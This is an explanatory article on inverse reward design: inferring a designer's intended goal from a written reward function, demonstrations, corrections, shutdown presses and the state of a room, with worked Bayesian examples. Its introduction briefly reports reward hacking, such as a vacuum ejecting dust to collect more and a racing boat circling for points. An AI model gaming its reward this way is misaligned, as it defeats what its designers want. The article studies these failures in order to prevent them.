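# Inverse Reward Design: Inferring What People Want from the Rewards They Write and the Feedback They Give

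## Why a written reward function is treated as evidence

Inverse reward design is the problem of working out what a person wants from a reward function they wrote. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation a machine can be in. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program (the agent) learns or plans to maximize the total of those numbers. Most work in the field takes the reward function as the definition of the goal. In 2017, five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed treating it as evidence about the goal instead, because a fallible person wrote it with particular situations in mind. Under their proposal, the agent uses the reward function to compute how probable various goals are.

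### Alice's robot

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to tell the two apart and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. Once deployed, the robot encounters lava. Its terrain classifier has no category for lava, so its output is arbitrary, as is the reward that depends on it, and the robot may drive straight in. Alice would have wanted a heavy penalty on lava, but she didn't include one because she didn't think of it.

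The usual formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function, and a horizon, which is the number of steps the agent has. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results. A feature is some measurable property of a state or trajectory, such as the number of grass cells the robot crosses. Much of the work on inferring goals assumes a linear reward, that is, a weighted sum of features:

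r(ξ; w) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙφₙ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, each φ is a feature and each w is a weight. Shi and Knox (2026) still use this form in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, citing an argument from 2000 that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and are generally sufficient, since any complications can go into the features.

An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong for Alice. Suppose her weights are +10 for reaching the target, −1 for each dirt cell, −3 for each grass cell and 0 for each lava cell. Compare them with a second set that is identical except for −100 on each lava cell.

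| Route | Total with no lava penalty | Total with −100 per lava cell |
|---|---|---|
| Training: path of 8 dirt cells | 2 | 2 |
| Training: shortcut over 3 grass cells | 1 | 1 |
| Deployment: detour of 8 dirt cells | 2 | 2 |
| Deployment: 2 dirt cells and 2 lava cells | 8 | −192 |

The two reward functions agree on everything in the training environment, the setting Alice had in mind. They differ only in the deployment environment, where the robot ends up, and there they differ completely.

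The reward Alice wrote is the proxy reward, and the one that would express what she wants is the intended reward, which papers often call the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give a precise test for when the gap between them matters. A proxy is misspecified in an environment if the best policy under the proxy earns less intended reward there than the best policy under the intended reward. Misspecification therefore depends on the environment, and the same reward can be fine on Alice's lawn but misspecified next to a lava field.

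Lava is an example of a negative side effect, where the agent does harm because the designer left out something that matters. King Midas, who forgot to exempt his food and his family from the golden touch, is an older example. In reward hacking, the designer does reward something relevant, but the agent finds a way to raise the score without achieving the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so that it can collect more, and a racing boat in a video game that circles for points and never finishes the race. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that a reward for high average speed, meant to stand for good traffic flow, can lead vehicles to block highway on-ramps. Both failures happen because the proxy matched the goal in every situation the designer considered.

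Engineers write reward functions anyway because programming the behaviour directly is worse. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) points out that nobody can directly write a program that reliably steers a robot through a cluttered room, but a person can state a goal and leave an optimisation algorithm to find the actions. However, a better optimiser is also better at exploiting any gap between the stated goal and the intended one. The agent can't take this gap into account because the intended goal appears nowhere in its calculations.

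### Bayes' rule and a model of imperfect choice

Treating something as evidence requires a rule for updating on it. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after an observation (the posterior) is proportional to its probability beforehand (the prior) times the probability of the observation if the hypothesis were true (the likelihood). Here the hypotheses are rewards a person might have intended, and the observation is something the person did.

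The likelihood requires a model of how people choose. The most common choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people tend to pick better options but sometimes slip. For two options a and b with values u(a) and u(b),

P(a) = exp(β·u(a)) / [exp(β·u(a)) + exp(β·u(b))]

where β, the rationality coefficient, sets how reliable the person is. Suppose Alice is out walking and has to choose between the dirt path and the grass shortcut from the table, worth 2 and 1 to her. With β = 1 she takes the dirt path with probability e²/(e² + e¹), about 73%. With β = 0 she might as well toss a coin, and with β = 5 she takes the dirt path more than 99% of the time.

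Now suppose the robot does not have her weights. It gives equal prior probability to two candidates, in which each grass cell lowers her reward by either 3 or 2. If the penalty is 2, the shortcut is worth 4, so she would take the dirt path only about 12% of the time. After the robot sees her take the dirt path, the posterior probability that the penalty is 3 is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or about 86%.

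The same calculation does not change the robot's beliefs about lava. Neither route contains any, so "Alice does not mind lava" and "Alice dreads lava" give her choice the same probability, and a robot that started at 50–50 stays there. This is the desired behaviour, because the robot has learned something about grass and still represents its uncertainty about lava as a probability. Inverse reward design applies the same reasoning to writing a reward function, assuming that people tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment.

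### From inverse reinforcement learning to inverse reward design

The idea of inferring goals from behaviour predates inverse reward design. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and began by characterising the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The central difficulty is that behaviour alone does not single out one reward function from this set. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) responded by combining prior knowledge with the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) gave a probabilistic model for noisy, imperfect demonstrations, such as real driving data, that applies the exponential rule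 above to whole trajectories.

The best reward to give an agent can differ from the thing one cares about. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and the fitness function an outside judge uses to evaluate its life. They defined an optimal reward as one that leads the agent to the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. They tested this in a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gains fitness for every step on which it is not hungry, and it cannot eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, the best one penalised being hungry and thirsty more than being only hungry, although water earns no fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one had a thirst penalty of this kind.

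In that work the designer compensates for the agent's limits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treated the designer as the limited party. They adopted the idea of a reward design problem, which has four parts: an intended reward, a model of the world the designer has in mind, a set of proxy rewards to choose from, and a model of how an agent will behave given a proxy. The designer knows the intended reward and looks for a good proxy, and the inverse problem is for the agent to infer the intended reward from that proxy. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from behaviour, while inverse reward design infers it from a written reward function.

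Inverse Reward Design compares interpreting a written reward function to the way people understand each other. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Similarly, a robot can interpret a reward function by considering what else the designer could have written.

### How often people write faulty rewards

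Inverse reward design is needed because competent people often write bad rewards. The best evidence for this is *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). In its survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. In its experiment, 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, tried to train an agent for Hungry-Thirsty in one-hour sessions. They had to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards: for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Each participant got $40, with a $10 bonus for finishing in the top ten.

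Each expert used four numbers to specify a reward for a toy task, and the reward had to work wherever the food and water were. The researchers computed the best policy under each reward and compared its performance with that of the best policy under the real task measure. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of participants had written a valid reward, but only 47% had when they were in opposite corners.

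Most participants (83%) ranked the states by how good each one seemed and turned the ranking into numbers. One participant gave the sensible-looking values of −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. But an agent adds up reward over 200 steps, so its best plan under these values is to stand at the water and keep drinking, collecting 0.3 each step. Only 30% of participants mentioned how reward accumulates.

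Many participants also tuned their rewards to the wrong thing. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's discarded reward scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms, while the submitted one scored 1,031.

Booth and colleagues see their findings as support for inverse reward design, and they are largely right. At least eleven of the thirty participants wrote a reward that worked in one layout and failed in another, which is Alice's mistake on a smaller scale. But the study is an imperfect test. The software drew a new layout each time a participant trained an agent, so nobody was designing for one known training environment. Five participants got even the easy layouts wrong, whereas inverse reward design assumes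 that the designer's reward works roughly well in the setting they had in mind. Ranking states one at a time is also a common habit that biases many people's rewards in the same direction, while the 2017 model treats designers' errors as independent noise.

Later studies are small but have similar results. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025), 11 practitioners only had to choose the better of two ready-made reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. When they saw only the reward functions, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and 55% of the practitioners did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each reward's ranking of trajectories matched a domain expert's, they chose correctly 93% of the time.

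*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a harder task, a simulated lunar lander with eight reward weights. Another 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a PhD, tuned the weights to match an expert's preferences. Five worked without the score. Agents trained on four of their five final rewards never landed on the pad, and one of those rewards gave points for crashing. Agents trained on the fifth succeeded 99% of the time, which brought the group's average to 20%. Rewards from the six people who had the score led to an average success rate of 63%, ranging from 0 to 100%. Because the test measured trained agents, some of these failures may come from rewards that are hard to learn from rather than wrong about the goal. The tuning was also slow, with people adjusting their weights about 50 times without the score and 44 times with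 it.

As of August 2026, Shi and Knox still describe expert reward design as largely trial and error. The designer writes a reward, trains an agent, watches what it does and edits the reward by hand. Treating the reward as evidence automates part of that loop and involves five tasks. The first is to interpret the input by deciding what Alice was choosing among and how reliable she is. The second is to infer a posterior over what she wants. The third is to act on that posterior, for instance by having the robot take the dirt detour while it is uncertain about her view of lava. The fourth is to ask her questions, because a robot that just avoids everything unfamiliar will, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The fifth is to revise the reward when the robot misbehaves anyway, ideally without starting over.

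## Inferring the intended reward from one written reward function

Suppose the reward function Alice wrote is her robot's only evidence of what she wants. To infer her intended reward, the robot needs to know which situations she was writing for, and it needs a model of how a fallible designer comes to write a particular reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get both from the reward design problem. The robot knows the training environment, the proxy reward functions Alice could have written, the one she did write, and the agent model, which describes how she expects the robot to behave under a given proxy. It doesn't know the intended reward, but it has a space of candidates.

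The robot still needs a record of the training environment after leaving it. If Alice developed her reward in a simulator, the simulator's maps are a reasonable record. If she also thought about situations she never simulated, the maps omit them, and the robot will underestimate how much she anticipated.

The inference includes an agent model because Alice chooses her numbers by imagining what a robot that takes them literally would do. She is like a speaker choosing words for a literal-minded listener, and the robot has to work out what such a speaker probably meant.

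### From an assumption to a formula

The central assumption is that the better a proxy works in the training environment, the more likely Alice is to write it. "Better" here means better by her intended reward. Four steps turn this into a probability:

1. Give the proxy, with weights w̃, to the agent model and let it plan in the training environment.
2. Average the features of the trajectories that result. Call this list of averages φ̃. If the robot always keeps to the dirt path, the entry for grass is 0.
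3. Score the averages with the weights w that Alice might intend. The expected intended reward is the weighted sum w·φ̃.
4. Apply the Boltzmann rule across all the proxies she could have written.

The result is the likelihood:

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σᵢ exp(β w·φᵢ)

The sum runs over every possible proxy i, and φᵢ is the behaviour that proxy i produces. (If the weights can take any value, the sum becomes an integral.) This is the same rule that described Alice's walk, except that her options are now reward functions instead of routes. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

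P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The numbers Alice wrote appear nowhere in the posterior. They matter only through φ̃, the behaviour they produce in training.

### Four candidates

A small invented example shows what the formula does. The two features are the number of grass cells and the number of cells of a terrain that never appears in training. Alice has one of four goals, each a set of weights on these features, and she can write any of the same four sets as her proxy. One training route crosses no grass and the other crosses two grass cells. Neither touches the unseen terrain. Suppose that β = 1, the four goals have equal prior probability, and the robot always takes the best route under the reward it has. Alice writes proxy a.

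A robot with proxy a, b or c takes the grass-free route, which is worth 0 under all four goals. A robot with proxy d takes the grassy route, which is worth −2 if Alice dislikes grass and +2 if she likes it.

| Alice's goal (grass, unseen terrain) | Z(w) | Probability that she writes a | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (−1, 0) | 3 + e⁻² ≈ 3.14 | 0.319 | 0.303 |
| b (−1, −10) | 3 + e⁻² ≈ 3.14 | 0.319 | 0.303 |
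| c (−1, +10) | 3 + e⁻² ≈ 3.14 | 0.319 | 0.303 |
| d (+1, 0) | 3 + e² ≈ 10.39 | 0.096 | 0.091 |

The robot is now about 91% sure that Alice dislikes grass, but it has learned nothing that helps it choose among a, b and c, which differ only on the unseen terrain. Trusting Alice more, by raising β to 5, lowers the probability of d to about 1 in 22,000 but leaves a, b and c equally probable, at about a third each. If the prior had made b twice as probable as c, b would still be twice as probable afterwards. So the robot's beliefs about lava come from its prior, and one of the paper's reviewers reasonably asked Hadfield-Menell and colleagues what that prior should be.

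The agent model makes some difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have Alice imagine a robot that takes each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its proxy reward, which is the maximum-entropy model from 2008, rather than a perfect planner. In this example such a robot sometimes takes the wrong route, so the proxies differ less in the behavior they produce, and Alice's choice is weaker evidence. The posterior probability of d is about 12% instead of 9%.

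Two goals get exactly the same likelihood when the differences in value between training routes are the same under both, as they are for a, b and c. This condition is a little stricter than the description by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who call rewards equally likely if they produce similar training behaviour. For example, if Alice only mildly dislikes grass, with weights (−0.1, 0), the best route is the same as under a, but she would write a with probability 0.262 instead of 0.319, because a mistake would matter less to her.

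Suppose Alice had written b, with an explicit −10 on the unseen terrain. The robot would take the same training route, so φ̃ and the posterior would be the same. If she put the −10 there because someone had told her about lava, the robot would be ignoring the most useful thing she wrote. This can be defended on the grounds that nothing in training could have shown her whether −10 was right, and she could have typed +10 without noticing.

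Alice's lava penalty is evidence of what she wants only if the robot's model of the environment she designed for includes lava. Suppose training includes a third route that crosses one cell of lava and no grass, and a robot with no preference between the two grass-free routes takes the clear one. If Alice writes a or b, the posterior is now about 36% for a, 53% for b and 11% for d. The probability of c drops to about 1 in 19,000, because an Alice who loved lava would have been very unlikely to write a reward that avoids it.

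### What the normalising constant does

In the four-candidate example, the posterior differs from the prior only because of Z(w), which measures how well Alice could have done with the other proxies. The grass-free route is worth 0 under every goal, so the numerator exp(β w·φ̃) is 1 for all four, and without Z(w) the posterior would stay at 25% each. If Alice liked grass, writing proxy a would have earned her two points less than writing proxy d, so she would have been unlikely to write a.

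The constant Z(w) also stops the robot from favouring goals under which everything scores well. Suppose both original training routes have to cross one extra grass cell to leave the garage. Alice's choice stays the same, but the numerator is now e⁻¹ for a, b and c, and e for d. A robot that ignored Z(w) would assign a 71% probability to Alice liking grass. If the extra cell were unseen terrain instead, the robot would be more than 99.9% sure that she loves that terrain.

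Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the robot uses the full formula. Adding the same vector φ₀ to the features of every training trajectory changes every trajectory's reward by the same amount, so the planner behaves as before and φ̃ becomes φ̃ + φ₀. The numerator and every term in Z(w) are then multiplied by exp(β w·φ₀), which cancels. The posterior therefore depends only on differences between trajectories, so the absolute scores of two candidate rewards are not directly comparable. This matters when the robot plans with several candidates at once.

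### Why the constant is hard to compute

With four proxies, Z(w) is a sum of four terms. Four weights with eleven possible values each would make 14,641 proxies. With 50 such weights, the number of features in one of the 2017 experiments, there would be more than 10⁵². For each term, the robot has to solve a planning problem to find out how it would behave under that proxy.

Bayesian statisticians usually handle sums they can't compute with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). An MCMC sampler moves from candidate to candidate so that, over time, it visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. To decide on a move, it needs only the ratio between two candidates' probabilities. The overall denominator in Bayes' rule, the probability of seeing this proxy at all, cancels from that ratio because it is the same for both candidates, but Z(w) doesn't cancel because it is different for each.

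A posterior with both problems is called doubly intractable. The term comes from *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay, 2012), first presented in 2006. According to *On Russian Roulette Estimates for Bayesian Inference with Doubly-Intractable Likelihoods* (2013), the overall denominator is a common but generally harmless difficulty, while a constant that depends on the parameters needs special methods. The two are easy to mix up. One of the 2017 reviewers mistook Z(w) for the overall denominator and suspected "substantial confusion here at the core idea", but changed their mind after the authors clarified the section.

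Exact methods exist. Murray and colleagues draw simulated data from the model at each step so that the unknown constants cancel. The 2013 paper uses random estimates of the posterior that are right on average. Both would take a lot of computation here. Each piece of simulated data would be a proxy that a designer with goal w might have written, and to compare the proxies she could choose from, the robot would have to plan under each one.

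### Sampling proxies

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One is to draw a manageable number of proxies at random and sum over those:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w·φᵢ)

The sum now runs over the sampled proxies only. The extra term at the front is for the candidate itself. In that term, φ_w is how the robot would behave if Alice had written exactly what she wanted. In experiments, this term helped. Hadfield-Menell later suggested why in his thesis. The largest exponential in a sum usually makes up much of the total, and no achievable behaviour scores higher under w than φ_w.

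The four candidates show why the extra term matters. Suppose the random draw produces only proxies a and b. Both lead to the grass-free route, so without the extra term, Ẑ(w) is 2 for every goal and the robot learns nothing. With it, Ẑ(w) is 3 for a, b and c and about 9.4 for d. The posterior probability of d is then 9.6%, close to the exact 9.1%.

Some copies of the paper print the front term without its exponential, or without β. The version above, which also appears in the thesis, must be correct, because the invariance result requires that shifting the features multiply every term by the same factor, exp(β w·φ₀), so that it cancels. Without the exponential, the term could also be negative.

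The robot works out the behaviour for each sampled proxy once and stores it, then solves one more planning problem for each new candidate. With 500 sampled proxies and 1,000 candidates, it solves 1,500 planning problems instead of half a million. This is manageable for small problems, but it is still a lot of computation when planning is slow.

### Pretending to have seen demonstrations

The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

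Z(w) ≈ (Σ_ξ exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β

This turns inverse reward design into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Under the maximum-entropy model, a person with goal w demonstrates trajectory ξ with probability exp(w·φ(ξ)) divided by the sum in the brackets. The probability of β separate demonstrations is the product of β such fractions. If the demonstrations' features average φ̃, this product is exp(β w·φ̃) divided by the sum raised to the power β. That is the approximate likelihood. So the robot solves the training environment with Alice's proxy and computes the average features of its own behaviour. It then infers her goal as if she had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

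In this version, β sets how many demonstrations the robot credits Alice with, and β is higher when the robot takes her to be a better designer. Hadfield-Menell also points out that Alice has an advantage over someone who really has to demonstrate, because she only states an incentive and the robot finds the behaviour. The invariance result still holds, because raising the sum to the power β gives the factor exp(β w·φ₀) that has to cancel.

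The table compares the methods on the four candidates, again with β = 1 and a perfect planner.

| Method | a, b and c (each) | d |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum over the four proxies | 0.303 | 0.091 |
| Sampled proxies a and b, no term for the candidate | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Sampled proxies a and b, with a term for the candidate | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| One pretended demonstration | 0.319 | 0.043 |

Pretended demonstrations make the robot overconfident about grass. Three of the four proxies lead to the grass-free route, so under the exact model, an Alice who likes grass still ends up with that route 29% of the time. If she chose directly between the two routes, she would take it only 12% of the time. A different set of available proxies would change the size of this error and could reverse it. Neither approximation gives the robot false confidence about the unseen terrain, since a, b and c remain equal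 throughout.

### Checking a computed posterior

Hadfield-Menell compared the two approximations by how often the robot drove into lava in a small simulated world. This tests the whole system, and a cautious enough planner can avoid lava even with a poor posterior. The result is therefore only weak evidence about whether the probabilities are right.

A more direct test is calibration. Suppose you simulate many designers, give each of the four goals to equal numbers of them, and have them write proxies according to the model. Among those who write a, 9.1% will have goal d in the long run, which matches the exact posterior. A robot that updates as if it had seen a demonstration computes 4.3%, about half the true frequency. This overconfidence is the dangerous kind of error if the robot then ignores unlikely goals.

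For larger problems, nobody can compute the exact answer by hand, but researchers can sometimes compare a faster method with a slow, trustworthy sampler. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) did this for rewards inferred from demonstrations. The test did not involve proxy rewards, so it is evidence about how well people can approximate this kind of posterior, but it does not validate either of the 2017 approximations.

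The older approach, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning from 2007, has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward it considers, which can mean thousands of times. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by working backwards. Their sampler, ValueWalk, explores possible Q-values instead of possible rewards. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then behaves optimally, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. Getting from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but getting back is a subtraction:

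reward = Q-value of the action − γ × (expected Q-value of the best next action)

If an action has a Q-value of 5, the best next action has a Q-value of 6, and γ is 0.9, then the immediate reward must be 5 − 5.4 = −0.4.

ValueWalk is still an MCMC method and struggles with large problems. The 2026 method, QVIRL, also works with Q-values but replaces sampling with variational inference, which chooses a convenient family of distributions, here Gaussians, and adjusts one until it fits the posterior as well as possible. Variational inference is much faster than sampling, but a badly chosen family can give the wrong answer. An earlier variational method, AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021, kept a distribution over rewards but only a single best guess for the Q-values, which makes the rewards look much more certain than they are. QVIRL keeps a distribution over the Q-values too,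 including how they vary together. These correlations matter for much the same reason that Z(w) does above. Adding a constant to all the Q-values in a state doesn't change which action a person would pick, so demonstrations can't determine the constant.

The comparison used 100 random gridworlds of 8 by 8 cells, with each cell's reward drawn from a Gaussian distribution. In each gridworld, a simulated expert with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of five steps, so at least 39 of the 64 cells never appeared in the data. Bajgar and colleagues used 5,000 samples from ValueWalk as the reference posterior and measured how close QVIRL and AVRIL came to it. They also checked how often a cell's true reward fell inside the range that each method gave 90% probability.

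| Method | True reward inside the 90% range | Distance from the reference posterior | Log density at the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk (reference) | 88.8% | 0 | −2.43 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 0.49 | −2.44 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 1.70 | −7.57 |

AVRIL's 90% ranges missed the truth almost half the time, even after tuning. AVRIL has a setting for how tightly it ties the rewards to the Q-values. If the setting is too loose, the posterior falls back to the prior, and if it is too tight, the posterior shrinks towards a single guess. Bajgar and colleagues chose the value that brought AVRIL closest to the reference on ten separate gridworlds, an advantage that QVIRL didn't have.

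The percentages in the first column are not enough to judge a method. A method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also score about 90%, because the true rewards were drawn at random. The other two columns, log density and distance from the reference, show whether a method has learned what it should from the data. Log density is higher when a method puts more probability near the truth. QVIRL does well on log density but does not match the reference exactly. Its predictions of what the expert would do differed from ValueWalk's by 0.207 on a scale from 0 to 1, not far below AVRIL's 0.250.

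The errors also affected behaviour. Bajgar and colleagues planned a policy for the average reward under each posterior and scored it on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and the best possible policy gets 100. ValueWalk's policy scored 75.4, QVIRL's 70.8 and AVRIL's −22.2. AVRIL's average rewards were wrong, pulled towards the prior. Overconfidence alone can't explain its low score, because planning for the average ignores how wide the posterior is.

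This is a fair test of the computation but not of the model of the person, because the simulated experts followed the Boltzmann rule with exactly the β that the methods assumed. A perfectly computed posterior can still be badly wrong about a real person who makes other kinds of mistakes.

The same check is also hard to run in larger environments, where it would be most useful, because there is no reference sampler to compare with. Bajgar and colleagues instead tested how well each method predicted expert actions it had not seen. On the Atari game Pong, which QVIRL learned from raw pixels, its average log-likelihood was −2.09, against −8.79 for AVRIL, although they calculated the two slightly differently. But predicting an expert's actions well in familiar places can't separate b from c, which differ only on terrain the expert never enters. In these larger environments QVIRL also fits its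 posterior only at the states in its training data, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding states the expert didn't visit, for example from trial runs of the learned policy. If none of those runs reaches lava, QVIRL's uncertainty estimate there is a neural network's extrapolation.

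## Reading other human inputs and combining them

Besides writing a reward function, Alice can give her robot evidence of what she wants by driving the route herself, picking the better of two routes, pushing the robot aside or switching it off. To use any of these inputs in Bayes' rule, the robot needs a likelihood for it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a single method for deriving a likelihood for most of the inputs researchers had studied. The 2017 likelihood for written rewards is a special case of this method.

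### One rule for many inputs

The recipe treats every input as a choice and has two ingredients. The choice set C contains the options the person was choosing among. The grounding function ψ maps each option to robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a sentence or a button press. The person then chooses by the Boltzmann rule:

P(c | r) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′)))

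Here c is the option chosen, r is a reward the person might intend, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option could lead to several trajectories, r(ψ(c)) is their average reward.

| Input | What the person chose | The alternatives | Behaviour the choice maps to | Desirable or undesirable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One trajectory | Every other trajectory they could have demonstrated | The same trajectory | Desirable |
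| Comparison | One of two trajectories | The other one | The same trajectory | Only better than the other; both may be bad |
| Correction | A push on the robot at one moment | Every other push, or none | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new point | Both: the bent path is better, the planned one worse |
| Switching off | Pressing the button | Leaving the robot alone | The path so far, then standing still | Undesirable: the rest of the plan was worse than stopping |
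| Written reward | One reward function | The others they could have written | What the robot does under it in the training environment | Desirable, in that environment |

The row for switching off is the least obvious. Suppose Alice's robot has crossed two dirt cells and is about to cross two lava cells to the target when she presses the button. The robot now stands still after two dirt cells, which is worth −2 if there is no penalty for standing still. Leaving it alone would have been worth 8 if she doesn't mind lava, and −192 if each lava cell is worth −100 to her. With β = 1, an Alice who doesn't mind lava would press the button about once in 22,000 times, and an Alice who dreads it would press it practically every time. So the robot learns from one press that she minds lava, which her written reward contained no evidence about. It doesn't learn how bad lava is, because she would still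 press the button more than 99.9% of the time if each lava cell were worth only −10 to her. It also doesn't learn which route she would have liked instead.

The recipe also covers the reasoning behind "some of the apples are red", because the choice set includes the other things the person could have said. If Alice says "Do not go into the water", a robot could obey by standing still, but she would have said something else if she had wanted that. Jeon and colleagues treat scolding similarly. Studies find that people training agents reward and punish relative to what they expected, so the method maps a punishment to the trajectory the person expected and compares it with what the robot did.

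Jeon and colleagues justify using the Boltzmann rule for all of these inputs with a modest assumption that people settle for good enough, so their choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. Of all the probability distributions that fit this assumption, the Boltzmann rule has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds no further assumptions. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

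The weak point is the choice set, meaning the options the person was choosing from. In a comparison, both options are known because the robot showed them to the person. For the other inputs, the robot has to guess which options the person considered, and a wrong guess leads to wrong conclusions about the reward.

### The state of a room as evidence

Alice also unintentionally leaves evidence of what she wants. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that when a robot starts work in a room where people have been living, the room is already roughly how they want it. If Alice often walks past a vase and it is still intact, she probably took care not to break it.

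To turn this into a likelihood, the robot considers every past that could have ended in the room it sees, and adds up how probable each one is for a person with a given reward:

P(room | r) = Σ P(past | r), over all pasts that end in this room

Suppose Alice would break a vase on half her trips across the room if she didn't care about it, and on 5% of them if she did (these numbers are invented). A robot that starts out considering the two equally likely and finds the vase intact after one trip is 66% sure that she cares. If the vase is still intact after five trips, the robot is 96% sure. If the vase stands in a corner she never goes near, it would stay intact whether or not she cared, so the robot learns nothing.

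Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, looks for the single most probable reward, because sampling from the full posterior was slow and noisy. It then adds this reward to the one Alice wrote, with a weight that the researchers tuned. In one of their gridworlds, a toy train stops if it goes ten steps without a new battery. The room started with two batteries, but the robot finds only one, and the train is running. Alice's written reward mentions only a purple door. A robot that follows it lets the train stop, and so do robots penalized for changing their surroundings, since using up a battery is a change. A robot that infers what Alice did in the past goes to the door but also delivers the battery to the train. It gets her motives slightly wrong, also inferring that she dislikes having batteries around, because the room would look nearly the same if she had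 wanted to get rid of them.

In these tests, the robot failed with the corner vase when it was given Alice's starting position, which was far from the vase. It assigned broken vases a weight near zero and walked straight through one. Without her starting position, it avoided the vase because it gave some probability to pasts in which she had walked by, even though she hadn't.

The original method needs a small world whose rules the robot knows completely. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the exact calculation with learned models that simulate backwards in time. The resulting agent reproduced a movement skill in a physics simulator from a single snapshot of an expert performing it. No such method can infer every preference. For example, people want the air to contain oxygen, but their actions aren't the reason it does.

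### Multiplying likelihoods

If Alice gives several inputs, and each depends only on what she wants, the robot can multiply their likelihoods:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r)

Jeon and colleagues tried this on a robot arm that has to trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They began with 1,371 candidate sets of weights and a written reward that worked in two training environments. Many candidates agreed with that reward in training but took the arm too close to the person or the table in two new environments. The researchers then improved one of the robot's trajectories and answered one comparison. Every remaining candidate gave the right trajectory in all four environments. This illustration assumes perfectly reliable answers, but it shows how two inputs that take little effort can supply information that a written reward leaves out.

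A robot can also combine several written rewards. Engineers usually test one reward function in several environments, and a change that fixes the robot's behavior in one often breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment and the robot reconciles them.

Say Alice writes rewards w̃₁ to w̃ₙ for environments M₁ to Mₙ. The derivation has three steps:

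1. By the rules of probability, the chance that a person with goal w writes all n rewards is a product. It has one factor for each reward, which may depend on the others.
2. Assume that she writes each reward with only her goal and that one environment in mind. Each factor is then P(w̃ᵢ | w, Mᵢ).
3. Replace each factor with the inverse reward design likelihood and multiply by the prior.

The result is:

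P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) × Πᵢ exp(β w·φ̃ᵢ) / Zᵢ(w)

Here φ̃ᵢ is the behaviour that reward i produces in environment i, and Zᵢ(w) is the normalising constant for that environment. As with a single written reward, only the behaviour matters. If she penalised grass by 3 in one environment and by 1 in another, and both penalties kept the robot on the path, the two rewards don't conflict.

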